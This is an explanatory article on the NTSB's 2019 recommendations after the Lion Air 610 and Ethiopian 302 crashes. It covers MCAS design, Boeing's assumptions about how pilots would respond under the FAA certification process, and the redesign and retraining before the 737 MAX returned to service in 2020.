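# The NTSB's 2019 recommendations on pilot response to automation failures in the Boeing 737 MAX

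## The two crashes and how airliners are certified

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine airliner that Boeing began delivering in 2017. Two crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down. The same reading also set off several warnings at once.

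The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) responded in September 2019 with *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 13-page report with seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that had approved the airplane. The report focuses on how Boeing and the FAA had come to rely on pilots to deal with such a fault quickly and correctly.

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. Its then chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that the NTSB does not set operating standards or certify airplanes, companies or people. Only the FAA could make any of the seven recommendations mandatory.

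Under Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention, Indonesia and Ethiopia each ran their own crash inquiry and controlled the release of information from it, as the NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* notes. The NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where the airplane was designed and built. Its investigators worked on the flight recorders of both airplanes, with technical advisers from the FAA, Boeing and General Electric. The NTSB also examined how the United States had certified the design, using the preliminary accident reports to establish what had happened in the air. The Indonesian investigators, the KNKT, published their final report a month after the NTSB issued its recommendations. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the fullest account of the Lion Air flights.

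### MCAS as Boeing first delivered it

The MAX is an updated version of the 737 NG with larger engines, which sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. According to the FAA (2020), the control column would have felt lighter than the regulations allow in a few flight conditions, such as the approach to a stall. Airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the regulations still cover them. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small adjustable wing at the tail) to push the nose down, so that a pilot pulling back would feel more resistance.

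MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the AOA reading passed a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at high speed. The stabilizer's full range is about 17 degrees. A 2.5-degree movement took a little over nine seconds, close to the length of the first automatic movement on each crash flight.

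The airplane has an AOA sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight and did not compare their readings. MCAS ran in one of two flight control computers, which alternated between flights, and each computer read the sensor on its own side.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the AOA reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. According to the KNKT, this logic was based on the assumption that crews would trim the airplane all the way back to neutral each time. Each new command moved the stabilizer from its current position, so if a crew trimmed only part of the way back, the stabilizer ended each cycle further nose-down than the last. The FAA found that after enough cycles, pulling on the column could no longer compensate.

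Boeing also removed a protection that pilots had on earlier 737s. Pulling the column back normally interrupts nose-down stabilizer movement. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still use a pair of cutout switches beside the thrust levers, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and then move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. Moving those switches is a step in the runaway stabilizer procedure, the memorized response to a stabilizer that moves by itself. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

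The AOA sensors fed other systems too. A false high reading could start the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. It could also corrupt the airspeed and altitude on one pilot's display, triggering the messages IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE. A further message, AOA DISAGREE, would have indicated a problem with the sensors. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but in the delivered software it worked only with an optional gauge that about a fifth of airlines, not including Lion Air, had bought. Boeing had found the discrepancy in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

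### Three flights

The first flight with the fault landed safely. On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left AOA sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21° too high, but the installation test did not reveal the error. That evening the airplane left for Jakarta as flight 043. The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. The IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts appeared, and a warning light came on for a pressure difference in the system that gives the control column its feel.

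The captain compared the displays, saw that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, and the first officer found the control column heavy. An off-duty MAX pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned the captain that the airplane was diving. After repeated trimming against the automatic movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. He put them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, and he cut the trim out again for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, and flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. They reported the disagreeing instruments and the feel light to maintenance, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches.

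The airplane took off again the next morning as flight 610, with the same sensor and a different crew. The recorder showed that the two sensors' readings differed by about 20° throughout the flight. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and within 40 seconds the first officer had called out both disagreement messages. He asked air traffic control for the airplane's altitude and, later, its speed. The captain called for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed and got no response.

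Two minutes after the nose came up, the flaps were fully retracted and the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up and extended the flaps again for a couple of minutes. During that time the first officer searched the handbook for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, told the captain he could not find it, and finally found it on page 10.1. He was starting to read it as the flaps retracted a second time.

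Over the next six minutes the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself more than 20 times. The captain countered each movement, mostly holding the trim between 5 and 6 units on a scale where 0 is full nose-down. After he handed over control, the first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, at first countering eight seconds of nose-down movement with one second of nose-up trim. In less than a minute the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force, while the certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull in testing. The airplane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute when the recording ended.

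The KNKT concluded that this crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer. It blamed their difficulty controlling the airplane on the multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and frequent radio calls. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the final report lists nine contributing factors. The KNKT's findings extended beyond Boeing, as the miscalibrated sensor had passed through a repair shop and an installation test before it flew.

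The FAA received the KNKT's first analysis of the recorder data on November 4 and judged the next day that the risk required urgent action. On November 7 it issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51, a legally binding order that expanded the runaway stabilizer procedure in the MAX flight manual. The new text described how a false AOA reading might appear in the cockpit, including nose-down forces that grew as the stabilizer kept moving. Pilots were to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The FAA meant the directive as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software.

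This choice was based on a reading of flight 043. That crew had handled the failure, and the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior awareness could do the same using existing procedures. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, when the next crew to face the same fault in the same airplane had been unable to handle it.

Four months later, the fault appeared in a different airplane, with a much larger error. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 lifted off from Addis Ababa, its left AOA reading jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right. The captain's stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude messages and a Master Caution alert appeared. After the flaps retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed partway back, but five seconds after he stopped, the stabilizer moved nose-down again. He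 fully countered the second movement, but the airplane was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the data are consistent with their having used them.

This crew had therefore reached the step that the directive stressed. But the stabilizer was already out of place, the electric trim no longer worked, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the airplane level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests that the switches were back in their normal position. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the nose went down.

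The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site pointed to a link with the Lion Air accident. The airplane did not return to service until the FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020.

### How the FAA approves an airliner

In the United States, the manufacturer must show by analysis, tests or both that a design meets the FAA's regulations, and the FAA decides whether it has done so. Since 2009 the FAA has authorized a unit inside Boeing to make many of these compliance findings on its behalf. The KNKT cites a 2011 government audit which found that such delegates had made about 90 percent of the findings for a new aircraft at one manufacturer. Boeing applied in 2012 to add the MAX to the 737's existing type certificate, which dates from 1967, rather than certify it as a wholly new airplane, and the FAA approved the addition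 in March 2017. This route allows a manufacturer to reuse some of the earlier analyses and tests.

Much of the certification work for systems such as MCAS falls under the regulation 14 CFR 25.1309. It requires manufacturers to analyze how a system can fail, what each failure would do to the airplane and its occupants, what warning the crew would get and what they would have to do about it. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The full analysis is called a system safety assessment. An early part, the functional hazard assessment, lists what could go wrong with each function and gives each case a severity rating, called a hazard classification.

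The guidance in force when Boeing certified the MAX was the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which describes an accepted but not mandatory way to comply. Engineers usually speak of four classes of failure severity, and the NTSB lists the same four in describing Boeing's analysis, but the circular has only three. In the circular, failures that others call "hazardous" fall at the severe end of "major".

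| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour in the 1988 circular |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | May be more frequent than about 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous ("severe major") | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | No separate limit: less than for other major failures, at a figure agreed with the FAA |
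| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | About 1 in a billion or less |

Many accounts give a limit of 1 in 10 million for hazardous failures. According to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*, that limit comes from a 2002 draft revision of the circular that the FAA never formally issued, though it accepted manufacturers' proposals to use it. The KNKT applies the same number to the whole "improbable" range, but in the 1988 text that range runs from about 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

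In this analysis, the manufacturer may assume that a crew will respond correctly to a failure if they can do so in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The FAA considered it unfeasible to put a probability on crew error, so the calculation in effect assumed that pilots would never fail at a reasonable task. In return, the design had to keep crew errors to a minimum, with warnings that were "timely, rousing, obvious, clear, and unambiguous".

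A hazard classification can therefore depend on what the manufacturer expects pilots to do. A stabilizer that keeps pushing the nose down is catastrophic if nobody stops it, but much less serious if the crew stops it within seconds. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation, in which MCAS moves the stabilizer when it should not, as "major". Under the circular, except in very unusual cases, a failure that a single fault can cause does not count as rare enough for the catastrophic class. If Boeing had rated unintended MCAS operation as catastrophic, an MCAS that depended on one sensor would have been very hard to approve.

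## What the NTSB found about Boeing's assumptions

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation as "major" on the assumption that pilots would notice the stabilizer's movement, stop it and recover without great difficulty. The NTSB found that the evidence for this assumption was a simulator test of a much simpler emergency than the one three crews later faced.

### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing described to the NTSB four assumptions that it had made about crews when it assessed MCAS failures. It used the same ones for the flight controls of all its models:

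1. Pilots will readily recognize a control input that they did not make, and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to relieve any extra control force, by re-trimming or by changing the airplane's configuration or flight conditions.
4. The crew will follow the memorized procedures that they have trained on.

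These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules. Two regulations on control systems, 14 CFR 25.671 and 25.672, allow a manufacturer to rely on the pilot for the first response to a failure, as long as that response needs no exceptional skill or strength. The pilot can switch the system off or override it by moving the controls "in the normal sense", such as pulling back when the nose drops.

The third assumption came from Advisory Circular 25-7C, the FAA's 2012 guide to flight testing. Its passage on how hard a pilot may have to push or pull treats heavy forces after a failure as brief, because the FAA assumed that the pilot would trim them away at once. The FAA's assumption is weak evidence of what an airline crew will do with a stall warning going off, though it may be a workable convention for setting force limits in a test.

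The first assumption was also a poor fit for MCAS. Pulling back on the control column did not interrupt MCAS, so a pilot who pulled back could hold the nose up for a time while the stabilizer kept moving.

### The simulator test

Boeing had pilots experience unintended MCAS operation in an engineering simulator to judge how severe it would be. The simulator moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever the cause.

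Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation left out the false AOA reading, as well as the stick shaker and the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE messages that it can trigger. The NTSB did not find these warnings in the stabilizer trim safety assessment either.

Internal emails in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) show that Boeing's engineers had considered false AOA readings. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single AOA sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs in a low-speed maneuver. Another engineer doubted that this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

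At a review meeting on June 22, 2016, engineers discussed false AOA readings and decided against a redesign. According to the notes, other systems such as the stick shaker would also react to the same failure, and "MCAS is small in comparison". So the engineers knew MCAS could activate alongside other warnings, and took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

Another Boeing analysis, of single and multiple failures across the airplane, might have revealed the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains why it did not. The FAA set up the review panel after the second crash, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel found that Boeing had examined only the AOA scenario it considered the worst, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already considered that combination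 catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never examined a single false reading, the fault that occurred on all three flights.

### What the "major" rating allowed

Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for the rating. First, pilots would notice the stabilizer's movement through the trim wheel, the flight path or the column. Second, they could return to level flight with the column alone or with stabilizer trim. Third, they would recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for one, although MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts.

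The "major" rating applied to normal flight. It allowed unintended operation about once in 100,000 flight hours, and Boeing could meet it with one sensor and no cross-check. For the more extreme maneuvers that MCAS was originally meant for, Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous", with a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. However, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing also took credit for how rarely an airplane flies that way, which it put at one-thousandth of the time. The sum works out as follows:

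1/1,000 (chance of being in those conditions) × 1/10,000 (chance of the system failing) = 1/10,000,000

The system could therefore fail ten times as often as the "major" rating allowed in normal flight and still meet the "hazardous" limit. The panel objected to this method because it thought the FAA guidance that supplied the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

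If Boeing had rated the failure "hazardous" in normal flight, it could not have used that allowance, and unintended MCAS operation would have had to be 100 times rarer than the "major" rating required. A single AOA sensor would probably not have been reliable enough, so Boeing would have had to compare readings from the two sensors or limit what MCAS could do using only one. The sensors sit outside the fuselage near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of AOA sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

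A "catastrophic" rating would have all but ruled out relying on a single sensor, however dependable. Boeing already used two sensors in the version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker.

Boeing could have reconsidered its assumptions in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the function could move the stabilizer farther. The NTSB notes that pilots tried the change in a simulator and Boeing decided that the ratings were still valid. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the written safety assessment covered only an earlier version of the software, with high-speed values. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the assessment.

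### What the crews did and what the NTSB concluded

The crew of flight 043 started the runaway stabilizer procedure late, the crew of flight 610 never carried it out, and the crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches while the airplane was still out of trim. Flight 302's captain first trimmed against MCAS about 12 seconds after the stabilizer began to move.

The NTSB observed that the crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It first concluded that the assumptions in Boeing's functional hazard assessment of uncommanded MCAS function "did not adequately consider and account for" the impact that multiple cockpit alerts and indications could have on pilots' responses to the hazard.

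This finding concerns Boeing's analysis. When the NTSB (2019) released the recommendations, Sumwalt said that the report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots involved", which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The NTSB also did not present an experiment comparing crews with and without the extra alerts, so it could not say how much of the delay the alerts had caused. Its argument does not depend on that figure, because Boeing had relied on a prompt response to this failure without testing whether crews would respond promptly when all its symptoms appeared together.

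The NTSB also faulted the FAA, whose guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly. The regulation 14 CFR 25.1322 required alerts to be intelligible even when several appeared at once, but the FAA had not clearly told manufacturers how to account for multiple alerts in their assumptions about pilots. Since Boeing had followed accepted guidance, the NTSB was concerned that other airplanes might have the same weakness.

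FAA staff had nearly reached the same view before the second crash. In January 2019 an FAA office began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the office's draft found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that Boeing and the FAA had both made faulty assumptions about pilot reaction times. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when flight 302 crashed, and the agency never finished it.

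### How quickly pilots react

The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the source of the expected reaction times. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a failure and three more to react. These times set how long test pilots wait before starting to recover from a failure, but the panel found that manufacturers seemed to use the same four seconds to predict how airline pilots would perform. In that time, MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree, which Boeing expected pilots to handle. After ten seconds, MCAS would have completed its full 2.5-degree movement.

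The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second allowance dates back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and what to do. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

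Boeing had some evidence of its own from two test pilots' simulator sessions, which an engineer described in a November 2012 email obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Each pilot faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, which gets steadily tighter. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the outcome "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

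Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating for this maneuver, reasoning that pilots typically responded in about four seconds and that crews would be trained and work together. The slow result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it, and no rule required Boeing to do so. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told committee staff that he had not known about the result at the time.

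The test shows that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time to respond, and that Boeing knew the possible consequences of such a delay. It cannot show how long a typical crew would take after takeoff, because it involved two pilots in a maneuver that airline crews do not normally fly, years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. CBS News reported in its coverage of the House investigation that Boeing has acknowledged its assumptions about response times were incorrect.

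Boeing also applied its assumption that pilots would trim promptly to repeated activations. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing judged several unintended activations to be no worse than one, because the crew would return the airplane to trim after each. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that when Indonesian investigators used a MAX simulator to test activations that the pilot did not counter, the column became "too heavy" to move after only two.

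### Training or design

Some people concluded from the crashes that pilots needed better training, because a procedure for a runaway stabilizer already existed and flight 043's crew had used it and landed safely. The FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash had rested on much the same view. Boeing similarly told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had seen no need to redesign MCAS in 2016 because crews could manage a false AOA reading with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

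Differences in training between countries give this view some support. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that US airlines can only hire pilots with at least 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries accept a co-pilot with just a commercial license. Flight 302's first officer had held his commercial license for about three months and had 207 hours on 737s. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

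Broderick's *NTSB And FAA At Odds Over Pilot Performance Improvement* reports that the NTSB's recommendations put it at odds with the FAA and others over how to improve crews' performance in emergencies. But in a public statement quoted in CNN's *Boeing didn't adequately plan for pilot response to 737 Max system failures*, the FAA welcomed the recommendations and promised to review them carefully.

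Indonesia's final report, released a month later, found pilot errors and poor maintenance as well as shortcomings in design and certification, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). According to Euronews (2019), the report also blamed the crash on a failure to tell the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

Flight 043 is weaker support for the training argument than it first appears. Its captain used the cutout switches late and hesitantly, and a third pilot was sitting behind him. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure goes further than the Indonesian investigators and credits that pilot with recognizing the problem and telling the crew what to do. Inexperience does not explain the next day's crash of Flight 610, whose captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and whose first officer had more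 than 4,200.

Flight 302 exposed a problem with the runaway stabilizer procedure. With the electric trim cut out, the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand grows with speed and with how far the stabilizer is out of position. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned about crews using the cutout switches before restoring the trim. It found that MAX training included a runaway stabilizer exercise but did not specifically teach how speed affects the wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces. The panel recommended training on the wheel throughout the speed range, so the advocates of training were right that something was missing, but these crews could not have learned it by following their existing training more closely.

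The NTSB accepted that training and experience affect how well pilots respond, but said designers should limit the consequences of human error, a principle it described as generally recognized in the industry. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had similarly called for airplanes that better tolerate mistakes, especially wrong responses to a malfunction. The NTSB also cited the condition in the FAA's 1988 circular that designs minimize crew errors.

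Boeing's internal instructions for safe design set the same priorities. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, they called for engineers to consider removing a hazard, or controlling it through design features or warnings, before relying mainly on the pilot. The panel concluded that Boeing had not done this with MCAS.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure records the testimony of two prominent American pilots at a House hearing in June 2019. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, called the claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes "presumptuous and not supported by fact". Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, accepted that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but he wanted manufacturers first to design airplanes that "do not have inadvertent traps set for them".

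The NTSB wanted manufacturers to examine the full set of alerts first and then change the design, procedures or training as needed. The director of its aviation safety office told CNN that the methods should be "data-based". That meant watching how airline pilots reacted in simulators, instead of relying only on what veteran Boeing test pilots predicted.

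## The seven recommendations and the 737 MAX's return to service, 2019 to 2020

In a letter dated September 26, 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA its seven recommendations and asked for a reply within 90 days. Only the first was limited to the MAX; the other six dealt with how the FAA approves airliners in general, because the agency was still using the process under which it had accepted Boeing's assumptions.

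### What the NTSB asked for

In recommendation A-19-10, the NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing to revisit every MAX safety assessment in which it had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a flight control input they had not made. Boeing would have to consider how all the possible alerts and indications might affect that response. Where necessary, it would then change the design, procedures or training to make unexpected pilot actions less likely and less dangerous.

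Recommendation A-19-11 extended the same requirement to every other US-certified transport-category airplane, the FAA's class for airliners and other large aircraft. The NTSB did not identify another model with the same weakness, but other manufacturers had worked from the same FAA guidance. Regulators abroad often align their standards with the FAA's, so in A-19-12 the NTSB asked the FAA to tell them about A-19-11 and encourage them to check their own processes. It named the authorities of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Russia as examples.

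Manufacturers had no standard way to check their assumptions about pilots. The 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design, and had described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory". The NTSB thought researchers had probably developed better methods since then, but it did not name any. It asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, with help from industry and human factors experts, who study how people use equipment (A-19-13). It also asked the FAA to then add these methods to its regulations and guidance, and to re-examine the assumptions that its guidance already allowed (A-19-14).

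The last two recommendations dealt with the cockpit. In a modern airplane, many systems share data, so one failed part can set off an alert from each system that depends on it. The pilots then have to work out the cause from the alerts. The NTSB wanted the FAA to set design standards for system diagnostic tools that would show pilots which failure or action took priority (A-19-15), and then to require such tools on transport-category aircraft (A-19-16). It did not limit A-19-16 to new designs.

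Evidence for this dated back to at least 1996, when an FAA human factors team reported that the secondary warnings from a major failure could make it "difficult for the flightcrew to discern the primary failure" in some airplanes, and called for better diagnostic tools. A 2005 NASA study by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes explained that crews struggle because emergencies are stressful, pilots get little chance to practice for them, and several competing alerts can demand more attention than a pilot has. The pilot may then fix on one problem and respond late or in the wrong order.

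The NTSB also compared the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. On all three flights, bad sensor data produced a string of messages, though ice was a factor only on the A330. French investigators concluded that the messages on the A330's central failure display did not help the crew to see quickly that the airspeed probes were blocked, or to connect the messages with the right procedure. They recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) study a dedicated warning for such cases. That recommendation was closed by February 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate". The A330 example supports the NTSB's diagnosis, but it also shows how hard the remedy is, because the crew could not tell what was wrong even with a central failure display.

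Two of the seven recommendations depended on earlier ones. The FAA could not write new methods into its rules (A-19-14) until it had developed them, and it could not require diagnostic tools (A-19-16) until it had standards for them. The NTSB set no deadline for any of this work.

### The redesigned MCAS

At first the FAA and Boeing concentrated on when MCAS activated and reset. The FAA later took a broader view and decided that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. This principle addressed the NTSB's central complaint.

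Boeing asked the FAA to clarify its wording, because pilots are expected to respond to any abnormal event in reasonable time. The FAA declined. Its order setting the terms for the airplane's return, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), explained that the original design had required pilots to trim in a particular way, or to complete the runaway stabilizer procedure, in a relatively short time. With the new software, pilots could keep control with the column alone.

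The new MCAS reads both AOA sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period, the software shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on the SPEED TRIM FAIL warning light. The sensors on both crash flights differed by far more than that, so this check would have stopped MCAS each time.

Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the AOA rises past the threshold, and it cannot activate again until the AOA has dropped well below that threshold. Using the electric trim switches pauses MCAS but no longer resets it. A further limit stops the stabilizer before it reaches a position that pilots could not overcome by pulling on the column.

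The British Airline Pilots Association and families of those killed on flight 302 wanted a third source of AOA data. The software can detect a disagreement between two sensors, but it would need a third to identify the faulty one, discard its reading and keep MCAS running. The FAA answered that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so shutting the function off is an acceptable response to a disagreement. That answer is sound for MCAS, but a third sensor might also have helped pilots tell which of their instruments to believe, and the software change did not help them do that.

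Boeing and the FAA also found a fault that had played no part in either crash. A very unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could move the stabilizer, and the crew would have had to act in time to save the airplane. Boeing then had each of the two computers check the other's trim commands. If the computers disagree for a total of one second, the one that detects the problem blocks the other's commands. A-19-10 was meant to uncover this kind of hidden reliance on pilots, and the finding suggests that the NTSB was right to ask about more than MCAS.

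### New assessments, new tests and new training

Boeing had originally analyzed separate systems in separate documents. For the redesign, it wrote an integrated safety assessment covering MCAS, the systems that feed it and those it affects. The FAA used this document to trace failures from one system to the next, and concluded that no failure of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, required exceptional skill or an immediate response from the pilots.

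Boeing and the FAA then tested this conclusion on airline pilots. Boeing's original simulator test had left out the other warnings, but these crews faced the underlying failures. Four crews took part, three from US airlines and one from abroad, each with a captain and a first officer. The seven scenarios included an AOA sensor that read 40 degrees wrong, a sensor vane that broke off just after the nose came up on takeoff, and a computer that sent false trim commands. Boeing picked the scenarios for how hard the failures would be to detect and manage, and the FAA approved them. The crews were not told what to do. Specialists from EASA and Canada observed.

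This was much closer to what the NTSB wanted, but the test was small. Each of the four crews flew at least four of the seven scenarios. If none flew more than that, there were 16 runs, or an average of just over two crews per scenario. Even if all four crews had flown the same scenario, there was about a two-in-three chance that none of them would make a mistake that one crew in ten would make. The redesign makes this less worrying, since a crew that responds slowly should no longer lose control of the airplane.

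In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union jointly evaluated the procedures and training at London's Gatwick Airport with a larger group of pilots, drawn from airline crews of varied experience. The regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator. The FAA had earlier evaluated a first version of the new software and provisionally decided that ground training would be enough.

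In the simulator, pilots had to experience an MCAS activation near a stall, use the manual trim wheel to deal with a runaway stabilizer, and practice each approved way of turning the wheel, including both pilots turning it together. They also had to handle a false high AOA reading on takeoff that made the airspeed readings unreliable.

Boeing also revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual. The runaway stabilizer checklist now applies to movement that is continuous or "not appropriate for flight conditions", so pilots no longer have to decide whether repeated bursts count as a runaway. Under the checklist, pilots also control airspeed and use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column. It includes a note that the manual wheel is easier to turn at lower speeds.

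Pilots still had to decide which checklist to use first. The British Airline Pilots Association and Ethiopian Airlines Group asked for a single checklist that would cover both unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer for certain failures. The FAA refused because its checklists had to suit every possible failure. It added that with the new MCAS, the order in which pilots completed the two checklists was no longer critical to safety.

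The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the redesign safe and compliant with the rules. The board was an independent panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a government transportation research center, none of whom had helped certify the original airplane. They also wanted Boeing to give the IAS DISAGREE alert the right priority, so that pilots could more easily decide what to do first when their workload was high. This was a small, specific example of the problem behind A-19-15. The board did not make the change a condition of the airplane's return, and in November 2020 Boeing still needed to commit to a longer-term solution.

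### The dispute over the stick shaker

A faulty sensor could no longer make MCAS move the stabilizer repeatedly, but it could still start the stick shaker, which had run throughout flight 043. Several foreign regulators suggested adding an optional step to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, which cuts its power. Pilots' unions in the United States and Britain, Ethiopian Airlines Group and the aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates also asked for a way to turn the shaker off.

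The FAA agreed that silencing a false alarm would reduce noise and might reduce distraction and workload. Its own guidance called for a way to suppress a false alert if the alert interfered with the crew's ability to fly safely. The dispute was therefore over how badly a false stick shaker affected pilots. The design needed a way to silence it if the effect was "hazardous", but not if it was only "major".

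The FAA chose "major", based on simulator sessions with FAA and Boeing pilots, the tests with the four airline crews, and similar failures that crews had dealt with in service on the older 737 NG, which has no MCAS. The advisory board found no objective evidence for the more severe rating. As with the original MCAS, the classification depended on a judgment about how pilots would cope, but the evidence was better because it now included airline pilots' experience in the simulator and in service.

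The agency then tested the circuit breaker. Three FAA certification test pilots and three operations pilots, between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall, flew 42 cases over 15.5 hours of simulated flight. Some cases used collars that made the right breaker easier to find and pull.

All the pilots eventually managed to pull the breaker, but none could do it with their belt and shoulder harness properly fastened, and it took too much of their attention away from flying. One had to leave his seat and took a long time to find the breaker. The FAA also considered what would happen if a pilot pulled the wrong breaker nearby. In one case this silenced the shaker but created new hazards that the crew did not detect. The shortest pilot in the test was 5 feet 6 inches tall, but FAA rules require cockpit controls to be within reach of pilots as short as 5 feet 2 inches, so the results may have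 understated the difficulty.

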